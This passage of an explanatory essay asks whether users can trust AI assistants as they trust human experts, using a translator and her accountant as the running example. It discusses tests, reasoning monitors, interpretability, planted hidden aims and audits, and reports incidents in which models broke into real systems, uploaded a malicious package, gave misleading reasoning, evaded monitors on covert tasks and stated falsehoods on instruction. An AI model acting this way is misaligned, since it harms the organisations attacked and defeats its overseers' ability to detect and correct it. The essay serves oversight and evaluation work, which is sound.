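The result for reputation counts against the view that track records explain why people can trust experts. The result for competition may depend on the setting. *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, which used data on German garages, found that stronger competition lowered a garage's incentive to cheat. Competition failed in the laboratory when sellers faced no liability, but real garages face legal claims over bad repairs, so the laboratory and garage results may be compatible.

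The law could make developers liable for what their AI assistants tell people, much as it makes accountancy firms liable for their staff. To that extent, the difference between human experts and AI is one of degree, and lawmakers could reduce it. But the threat of a lawsuit can deter an accountant at the moment he is tempted to lie, whereas it affects an AI system mainly through the developer, who has a reason to look for deception and train it away but may fail to find it.

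Liability also works only if someone discovers the harm. A driver whose brakes fail has evidence to show a court, but if the translator overpays her tax because of bad advice, she may never find out. Guerrero makes the same point about rewards and penalties for experts in general, which must be tied to some fairly observable fact. Liability therefore protects people less against a selectively deceptive adviser, human or AI, than against a careless one.

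### Shared interests and signs of lying

Guerrero retells a story about China Southern Airlines, whose officials had to make sure that its computers could handle the date change at the start of the year 2000. The officials were on a flight as the new year began, so they had a strong reason to do the job properly. Most experts have less of a shared interest with their clients, but they usually have some. An accountant is subject to the same laws as the translator, and he probably doesn't want his neighbours to think he is dishonest.

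Even a dishonest accountant probably wants familiar things, such as money, so the translator can guess where he might cheat and question his fee or his advice to buy an investment from his brother. If an AI system has a goal of its own, it may be one that nobody knows. This is probably the deepest difference between the two cases. Developers can't remove it by making the system share its users' risks, as a pilot shares the passengers'. They would have to align the system, and a user who assumed they had done so would be assuming the answer to her own question, which is whether she can trust it.

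People also have some practice reading each other. Many become nervous when they lie, and humans may have evolved to notice. An AI's manner, by contrast, comes partly from training that rewarded whatever people liked. Suppose a model at first sounded hesitant whenever it lied. If raters disliked the hesitation but couldn't recognise the lies, training would remove the hesitation and the model would keep lying.

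This is a difference in kind, but it may not matter much, because people don't read experts very well. Guerrero considers judgements based on dress and manner unreliable and easy to exploit. A white coat can make someone seem like an authority on anything medical, and salespeople learn to look trustworthy as part of their job. The Athens researchers relied on satellite data, not on whether a driver looked guilty. If the translator trusted her accountant mainly for his honest face, she might be trusting him too much.

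### Descartes' demon

A sceptic might also compare a deceptive AI to the demon that the philosopher René Descartes imagined in 1641, which was powerful enough to deceive him about the whole external world. No observation could rule the demon out, yet people sensibly ignore it. If a deceptive AI is equally undetectable, perhaps people should ignore that possibility too.

Even when a user cannot detect that an assistant is deceptive, other people can. A demon that controlled everything the translator saw and heard would also control what her accountant told her. An assistant that deceives selectively controls only its own answers, so an accountant who checks a few of them at random may expose it. The argument also gives her no reason to doubt ordinary knowledge, such as her arithmetic or the date of the filing deadline.

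There is also a known way for a deceptive AI to arise. Wen and colleagues found that training on people's ratings can produce one by accident, but nobody knows of a process that produces demons. Further experiments on training could make deceptive AI seem more or less likely, which no experiment could do for the demon.

Even a rough estimate of the probability of deception can affect a decision, although Cotra's optimists and pessimists still disagree widely. In the example with 1,000 answers, the translator expected 4% of the answers she couldn't check to be wrong if she began with a 10% probability of deception, and 12% if she began with 50%. Suppose a wrong answer would cost her £500, and an accountant would find and correct it for £40. Her expected loss without him is £20 in the first case and £60 in the second, so he is worth paying only in the second. By contrast, no probability of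 a demon would make the accountant worth hiring, since the demon could deceive her through him too.

The comparison with the demon would become fairer if AI took over more of the checking. If one system advised the translator, ran the accountant's software and summarised the tax rules for both of them, they would have little independent evidence to check its answers against. The case for taking deception seriously would then depend mostly on what people knew about how the system was made.

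### The same accountant without the arrangements

People might still judge experts well by applying Goldman's five tests carefully. Levy denies this because he thinks applying them properly takes expertise. For instance, to tell whether a scientific consensus is independent enough to count, a person has to know how much researchers in that field normally rely on each other and how much is too much. He likens a layperson who tries to judge this to an expert who passes judgment on a field outside her own, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing.

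Levy thinks people use the tests to extend trust they already have. They will trust the experts of whichever institution they trust, such as the professors a university appoints. People who doubt climate science may care about credentials as much as anyone, but they accept them from unreliable sources. Levy's account explains disputes in which both sides include qualified people better than it explains everyday dealings with mechanics, since he accepts that a mechanic's record of successful repairs can be useful.

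Levy still thinks people who start out trusting reliable institutions can gain knowledge from experts without being able to prove that the experts are reliable. But whether they end up trusting the right people depends heavily on what their institutions are like. He compares this with the growth of large, anonymous societies, where buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller. Governments and trade associations developed other ways to vouch for goods, and he thinks we now need something similar for knowledge.

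Guerrero is more hopeful about some of the tests, but he also concludes that laypeople need institutional help. He proposes a public database of experts' qualifications, past successes and any evidence of dishonesty. Courts and journalists could pick experts from it at random, which would stop them from choosing only experts who tell them what they want to hear.

Suppose the translator and her accountant both moved to a country where anyone could call himself an accountant, no court would hear a complaint, and no rival or tax inspector ever looked at his work. If she remained his client, his office, his manner, his explanations and his record of getting her sums right could all be the same as before. She would still be unwise to trust him as much as she used to, because much of her trust had rested on safeguards that no longer existed. Her remaining grounds for trusting him would be close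 to those she has for trusting an AI assistant that nobody outside the company has examined.

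## What evidence about a system could show that it is aligned

A developer can examine an AI assistant far more closely than anyone can examine an accountant. The developer has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and records of the training that produced them, while the translator has only her conversations. The developer can also run identical copies of the model in the same situation, changing a single detail for each copy.

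These advantages help only if they lead to tests that a deceptive system would probably fail. Suppose a test raises a false alarm about 5% of aligned systems. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 95% divided by the percentage of deceptive systems that pass, so it depends on how many of them the test catches. Starting from a 10% probability of deception:

| Deceptive systems that the test catches | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of deception after a pass |
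|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 5.5% |
| 75% | 3.8 | 2.8% |
| 95% | 19 | 0.6% |

The rate at which a test catches deceptive AI systems is hard to measure because nobody has a collection of systems known to have become deceptive in ordinary training and to be good at hiding it.

### Behavioural tests at scale

A developer can test a model in thousands of situations and record what it does. If the model never misbehaves in 10,000 situations drawn at random from some range, the developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 situations in that range (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 5%). More tests would lower this limit, but it still would not apply to situations outside the range, or to real use if the model can recognise a test.

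In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the models connected. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and had never included a security exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution.

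In a test Anthropic built afterward, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The right test could therefore have caught the problem in Mythos 5 easily, but nobody had thought of it. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what their results mean for real situations.

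Developers can also search records of past behaviour. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. A later search covered about 481 million. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This kind of search can find break-ins because they leave traces, such as web addresses. A transcript with misleading advice about a home office has no such traces and looks like any other to a reader who doesn't know the rule.

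Behavioural tests catch deceptive models that are less careful or less capable, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld. But a model that recognised the tests, as current models often seem to, could have passed them.

### Reading the model's reasoning

If a model has to work out a deception in writing before it answers, a developer can read the plan. How strongly the absence of incriminating reasoning supports alignment depends on how often a deceptive model would write such reasoning down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

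METR noted that training a model to keep signs of misbehaviour out of its reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The reasoning may also misstate why the model acted. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed.

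Experiments that no user could carry out had changed its view. Researchers restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. If the model attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, making the environment look more real should have stopped the attack. Instead, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence without the rest of the transcript, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

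Anthropic attributes this to biased reasoning in pursuit of the task and found no attempt to evade oversight, but the reasoning was still misleading. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning after the event, missed this incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Separate monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

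Written reasoning also seems to be getting less informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which it considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Suppose that reading the reasoning would have caught 75% of last year's deceptive models but catches only 30% of this year's, and that it wrongly flags 5% of honest models in both years. A clean record would have lowered a 10% probability of deception to 2.8% last year, but would lower it only to 7.6% now.

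### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For example, they might find a pattern that usually appears when a model treats a statement as false, then check whether the pattern appears while the model is asserting something.

Evidence from inside a model would be harder for a deceptive model to fake. Two models that give the same answers where a user can check and different answers elsewhere must differ internally. If a model predicts what the user will check, it must compute that prediction somewhere. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, argues that a more capable model may get better at acting aligned in tests, but not clearly better at keeping the pretense out of its thoughts.

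However, researchers may not be able to recognise the difference. For example, one inspection method did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model. In the Mythos 5 investigation, Anthropic reports that the activations only "weakly suggested" a conflict between what the model said and its internal state. Re-running the model gave clearer results.

A search for hidden plans could also miss the best-documented kind of deception. If raters rewarded bad advice about home offices, the assistant may repeat that advice without predicting anything about the translator. Researchers would then need to detect that the assistant has the information to answer correctly but isn't using it. If training instead taught the assistant the wrong rule, they might find no conflict between its information and its answer.

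### Planting an aim and trying to find it

Researchers can estimate how often investigators would catch a deceptive model by making such models themselves. They train a model to have a hidden aim, then ask investigators who don't know the aim to find it. Researchers call models with deliberate flaws "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the aim of doing whatever it believed the scoring system used in training would rate highly. They first trained it on documents describing models with this tendency, then trained it to show some of the traits in the documents. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* recounts that the model acquired the other traits without further training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that had the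 weights and the training data discovered the aim. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

The fourth team was in roughly the translator's position, though with far more expertise, so its failure supports the view that users lack the access they need. But a single team may fail for other reasons, and three successes don't show that audits usually catch hidden aims. If teams with full access found hidden aims only 37% of the time, all three would still succeed about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, and with the same 5% false alarm rate, passing an audit would lower a 10% probability of deception only to 6.9%. Researchers would also have to audit some models without hidden aims to learn how often investigators raise false alarms.

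Planted aims may be easier to find than ones that arise in training. Marks and colleagues trained their model on documents describing the aim, so investigators could search for those documents. If the translator's assistant had learned to give bad advice because raters approved of it, the training data would contain the ratings but no description of the problem. Investigators in an exercise may also search harder because they expect to find something.

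Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is similarly cautious about deliberately created cases. Based on experience with training designed to produce misalignment, it concludes that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is only "somewhat unlikely" in Anthropic's models. It draws on other evidence to call such misalignment "very unlikely" overall.

Researchers can make the exercise harder, for example by training the model to deny its aim. They can also use it to test a training method before relying on it. The essay predicts that such tests will become the strongest evidence that a method is safe once models hide misalignment too well for people to evaluate them directly.

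### Whether investigators face the same problem

The investigators are also less capable than the system they study. If being less capable prevents the translator from detecting deception, it might seem to prevent the investigators too, and using better investigators would only postpone the problem.

Investigators can test a system without winning an argument with it or knowing more than it does. The researchers who re-ran Mythos 5 changed the evidence and observed whether its actions changed, which didn't require them to be better hackers than it was. A copy that sees one version of a situation doesn't know what the other copies are seeing, so it can't easily keep its behaviour consistent with theirs. The weights and training records are even better evidence, because the system can't rewrite them in response to an investigator's question.

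This reply may fail for a more capable system, which may be better at recognising an experiment and may then behave well in every version. The essay's case for interpretability is that there is no fundamental reason why inspecting a model's internals must get harder as models improve. It could still get harder, for example if a very capable model uses concepts that investigators don't have.

Investigators also depend on other AI systems, since nobody could read 9.2 million transcripts. Anthropic uses an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to monitor Mythos 5.1. In one test of whether a model could complete a covert task without the monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without written reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, against the weaker monitor Anthropic used when it released that model. Even with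 the better monitor, Mythos 5.1 therefore succeeded more often than Mythos Preview when it didn't reason in writing, and about as often when it did.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

In other dangerous industries, engineers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers writing one for a tax assistant might claim that it doesn't systematically mislead its users, divide this into smaller claims about its training and behaviour, and give evidence for each. A critic could then see which claims the conclusion depends on.

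OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models improve, which makes it hard to keep the arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover alignment tests, containment, monitoring and incident investigation. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds at which such recognition would block further progress, The Indian Express reports.

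In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his concerns is that a list of the remaining risks can leave out the one that matters.

The translator has a more basic reason for caution, which is that the guidelines cover the model's training, not its later use by the public. Much of the protection they describe comes from containment. Cutting a model off from the internet can stop it from breaking into a company, but it doesn't make the model's tax advice honest. A developer could therefore have a good case that training is safe without having shown that the model is aligned.

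Anthropic's risk report is structured much like a safety case. It argues from eight main claims, the first being that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Much of the other evidence depends on this claim, because the absence of observed misalignment is reassuring only if a misaligned model would probably have shown it. The claim therefore has the same role in the argument as the catch rate in the table. The report lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find than Anthropic expects. Selective error is an example of this context-dependent misalignment.

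### The developers' own assessments

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged that the risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing to a catastrophe was very low, but not fully negligible. In February 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a similar rating, reasoning that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, the risk from that model was still rated "very low" in July, though higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5.5 "low", which is higher than "very low", taking the rating from the August risk report.

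Anthropic says it raised the rating in August because the cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain, though it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower one. The change doesn't mean that Anthropic had found Opus 5.5 to be less aligned than Opus 5. Raising the rating is a reasonable response when a developer learns that its tests have missed something. If the developer lowers its estimate of the catch rate from 75% to 50%, the probability that a model that has already passed is deceptive rises from 2.8% to 5.5%, even though the model has done nothing new.

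These ratings concern catastrophic harm, so a model could deserve a low rating and still mislead the translator about her spare room. Other findings are more relevant to her. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low. A developer and someone who has to pay the tax may disagree about what counts as low harm.

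Later statements have not restored the earlier confidence. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents. In November, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it relies heavily on restricting what its models can reach.

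By December, OpenAI was proposing limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing a limit. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. It would set the limits partly by how well a model predicts text. It has published its own models' scores, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

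## Whether outside institutions can vouch for a system on users' behalf

The translator couldn't judge a developer's risk report just by reading it. To decide whether a model is likely to have strong covert capabilities, she would need to know how good the tests for them are. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more information would not solve this problem, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret and the rest takes expertise to interpret. Someone else would have to examine the system and tell her the result.

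### Guarantees in place of trust

Manzini and colleagues describe a distinction that some philosophers draw between trust and confidence. A patient who trusts his doctor believes something about the doctor's motives or commitments. At an unfamiliar hospital he has no such beliefs about the staff, but he may still be confident that they will look after him because he knows that laws, professional norms and certificates govern their work. This confidence is "assured reliance", which means dependence based on outside norms and guarantees rather than on beliefs about the adviser.

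On this view, people who can't form beliefs about an adviser's motives need assurances that make trusting it less necessary, especially if its interests may conflict with theirs. The translator is in this position with her assistant. With assured reliance, she would instead need to know whether the people who examined the assistant could have found a problem and were free to report it.

Manzini and colleagues propose gathering evidence at three levels: the design of the assistant, the practices of the organisation that makes it, and governance by third parties. For a tax assistant, evidence about design might include how well the assistant answers home-office questions. Evidence about the organisation might show whether managers have ever delayed a release because of bad results. The translator would get most of this evidence from the company that sells the assistant, so she also needs a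 third party to tell her whether the evidence is accurate and complete.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, not just single models. An auditor may be right that a company's best-known model is safe while the company runs a riskier one elsewhere. A change to a system's instructions, filters or tools can also outdate a recent audit, so the translator may not be using the system the auditors examined.

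They grade audits by how far outsiders can rely on the conclusions:

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model from the outside, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | No glaring problems in one system, if the company's statements are true |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training records, safety documents, staff interviews | Direct evidence of what the company does in the areas sampled |
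| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data, decisions and safety-related messages | Conclusions very likely to be true, barring highly sophisticated deception |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings | Conclusions hold even if the company is determined to cheat |

They roughly estimated that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. In January 2026, they thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second within months, and thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if investment began soon.

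Only the fourth level is designed to detect active deception, because auditors at the other levels take some evidence on trust. First-level auditors largely accept what the company tells them. Second-level auditors collect their own evidence, but assume that the areas they sample resemble the rest and that the company isn't trying to deceive them. The translator would make a similar mistake if she treated her 300 checked answers as a fair sample of all 1,000.

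Third-level auditors can look at anything and should detect most concealment, but they assume that their monitoring equipment works, so a company that had tampered with it might still hide a training run. Fourth-level auditors would test the equipment too. They would use computer hardware that produces proof of what it has run, several audit teams with no shared dependencies, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues compare this with verifying an arms control treaty.

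### Deceptive companies and deceptive models

The fourth level is meant mainly to rule out deception by the company, such as hiding a training run or disclosing only favourable results. A model can also deceive, by behaving well during the audit and misleading the translator afterwards, and an honest company can sell such a model without knowing it.

The levels only partly address deception by models. First-level auditors test a model much as a very skilled user would, so a model that recognised the tests could pass them. Second-level auditors also look for sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly in a test, and can examine the model's internals to find it. The third level adds extensive interpretability research, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that alignment techniques may still have weaknesses that nobody in the industry knows about.

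Most of what the fourth level adds would detect deception by people rather than by models. For example, tamper-evident records could prove that a developer trained its assistant exactly as it claimed. But if nobody knew whether such training produces selective error, the translator would learn nothing from this proof about the risk to her tax return. An audit can catch only the deceptive models that the best available tests and inspection methods would detect.

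But those methods work only if the material auditors receive is authentic and complete. If a company could choose which version of a model they examined, or remove incriminating transcripts first, even an excellent test might miss a deceptive model. Auditors therefore have to rule out deception by the company before they can be confident about the model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised to do the same. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic then announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values.

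On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary one-page accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The accord has no legal force.

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

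| Assessor | Subject | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months, talking to employees OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its monitors missed | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
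| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

These assessments address deception by models more directly than most of the four audit levels do, but they are weaker on deception by the company. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The assessments seem to fall between the first and second levels in length and access.

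They also focus on models during training and internal use, not on the advice the public receives. Transluce's work is probably the most relevant to the translator. If OpenAI's tests can't detect deception in training, a model that gives misleading tax advice could pass them.

### What the law requires

Evaluators depend on companies for access, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how thorough they must be.

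Illinois has gone furthest in the United States towards having outside institutions vouch for AI systems. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. California has passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Under the verification model, as CNBC describes it, a government licenses private bodies to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, contains a similar provision.

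The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them. But since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine the developer. An evaluator with this legal backing doesn't need to stay on good terms with the company to get access.

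Governments can also act after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that this was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But a lawsuit, like other forms of liability, depends on somebody noticing the harm.

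### Disputes over money, access and publication

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the embedded evaluators' work. According to CNBC, Anthropic said in its announcement that the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies as part of a separate business relationship. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict of interest in either company's press release.

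Refusing payment removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with them because it needs access to their unreleased models and receives free computing. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs.

Evaluators often have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, although OpenAI had agreed to five. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

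Assessors' access to employees is also contentious. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. She says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

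OpenAI can also ask assessors to remove confidential information from their reports. thezvi quotes Apollo Research's terms, which don't allow OpenAI to request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish information from an employee if OpenAI won't formally confirm it and Apollo can't establish it independently, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

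Evaluators' right to disclose redactions may matter more to users than the redacted details, which few users would understand. In an earlier pilot, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Under such terms, a reader can't tell a good result from a bad one whose worst part has been removed.

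### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three claim that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that a company representative told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

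OpenAI rejects this account, saying that the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it remains committed to outside evaluation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't disclose, and a company that gives outsiders access needs rules about confidential information. But whoever is right, the dismissals could make future audits less informative. An employee who isn't sure what they're allowed to share may decide it is safest to tell auditors nothing. Balesni says former colleagues are already afraid to speak.

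### How a user could judge an auditor

The translator now has to decide how far to trust the auditor. She can't observe the audit, and a careless or corrupt auditor can issue the same certificate as a good one.

Shareholders in the American energy company Enron relied on an outside auditor that Enron itself paid. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, approved Enron's accounts year after year while Enron used separate entities to keep large debts off its books. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off its Enron work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff had destroyed documents. The Supreme Court overturned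 the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had a famous name to protect and could expect lawsuits if its audits failed, but reputation and liability weren't enough to keep it honest. Shareholders couldn't tell this from its signed opinions, though they could have read in Enron's filings that Andersen earned more from other services than from the audit.

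A user can find out similar facts about an AI auditor, such as who pays it, what else it sells to the company, and whether it can publish without permission. Carl Bass's case is also a reason to ask who chooses the individual auditors. OpenAI must approve the members of Transluce's team in advance, on grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those grounds are reasonable, but a company with this power could also use it to keep out auditors likely to cause it trouble.

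The effect of a doubtful auditor is easy to calculate. As before, a pass from an honest auditor who catches 75% of deceptive systems, with 5% false alarms, lowers the translator's probability of deception from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose there is a one in five chance that the company has captured the auditor, who would then pass anything. The chances of a pass become

- 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 100% = 96% for an aligned system;
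- 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100% = 40% for a deceptive one.

The likelihood ratio falls from 3.8 to 2.4, and a pass lowers the translator's estimate of the chance that the system is deceptive only to 4.4%. If the chance of capture were one in two, a pass would lower her estimate only to 6.6%. Better tests can't fully make up for this. Even if the honest auditor's tests caught every deceptive system, a one in five chance of capture would leave her estimate at 2.3%, hardly better than the 2.8% she would get from imperfect tests and an auditor who was certainly honest.

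An unfavourable report is good evidence that an evaluator is independent, because publishing it risks the evaluator's access. METR and Redwood's report on OpenAI's monitoring is some evidence of this kind. But a captured auditor could make selective errors too, by criticising minor faults and overlooking serious ones.

Someone with more access than the translator can test for this. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects samples of auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Such a body could repeat some audits, or plant flaws in a model and check whether the auditors find them.

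Somebody would have to oversee this body as well, but auditors are easier to investigate than a deceptive AI. They are people with familiar motives, they leave invoices and emails, and their colleagues can testify against them. An investigator can more easily find out whether a firm took money for other work than whether a model predicts which answers its user will check.

### Capture and shared blind spots

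Companies can influence the rules as well as the auditors. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI have called for regulation while promoting their own plans for it. Both companies endorsed California's two auditing laws, and OpenAI's head of global affairs told one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that he supported its provision on verification bodies. A company's support doesn't show that a law is weak, since an honest company would also want good auditors. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping stuff" unless governments oversee them.

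Honest auditors can still fail if they all miss the same thing. When two firms use the same tests, the second firm's approval adds little to the first's. Pooling different kinds of expertise helps more, because an interpretability researcher, an accountant and someone who has interviewed the staff are less likely to all miss the same problem than three people running the same test.

Auditors may also depend on the technology they are auditing. The researchers from METR and Redwood who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent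 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had to decide how far to trust an AI's account of records they had no time to read.

### Counting the failures

Aviation shows how well outside checks can work. Regulators must certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers, who board without being able to assess the design themselves. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Certification doesn't explain all of the improvement, because engines, pilot training and air traffic control also got better. But passengers have good evidence that the whole arrangement protects them.

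Even aircraft certification has let a deception through. Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the software involved. Within days of the second crash, authorities around the world grounded the aircraft.

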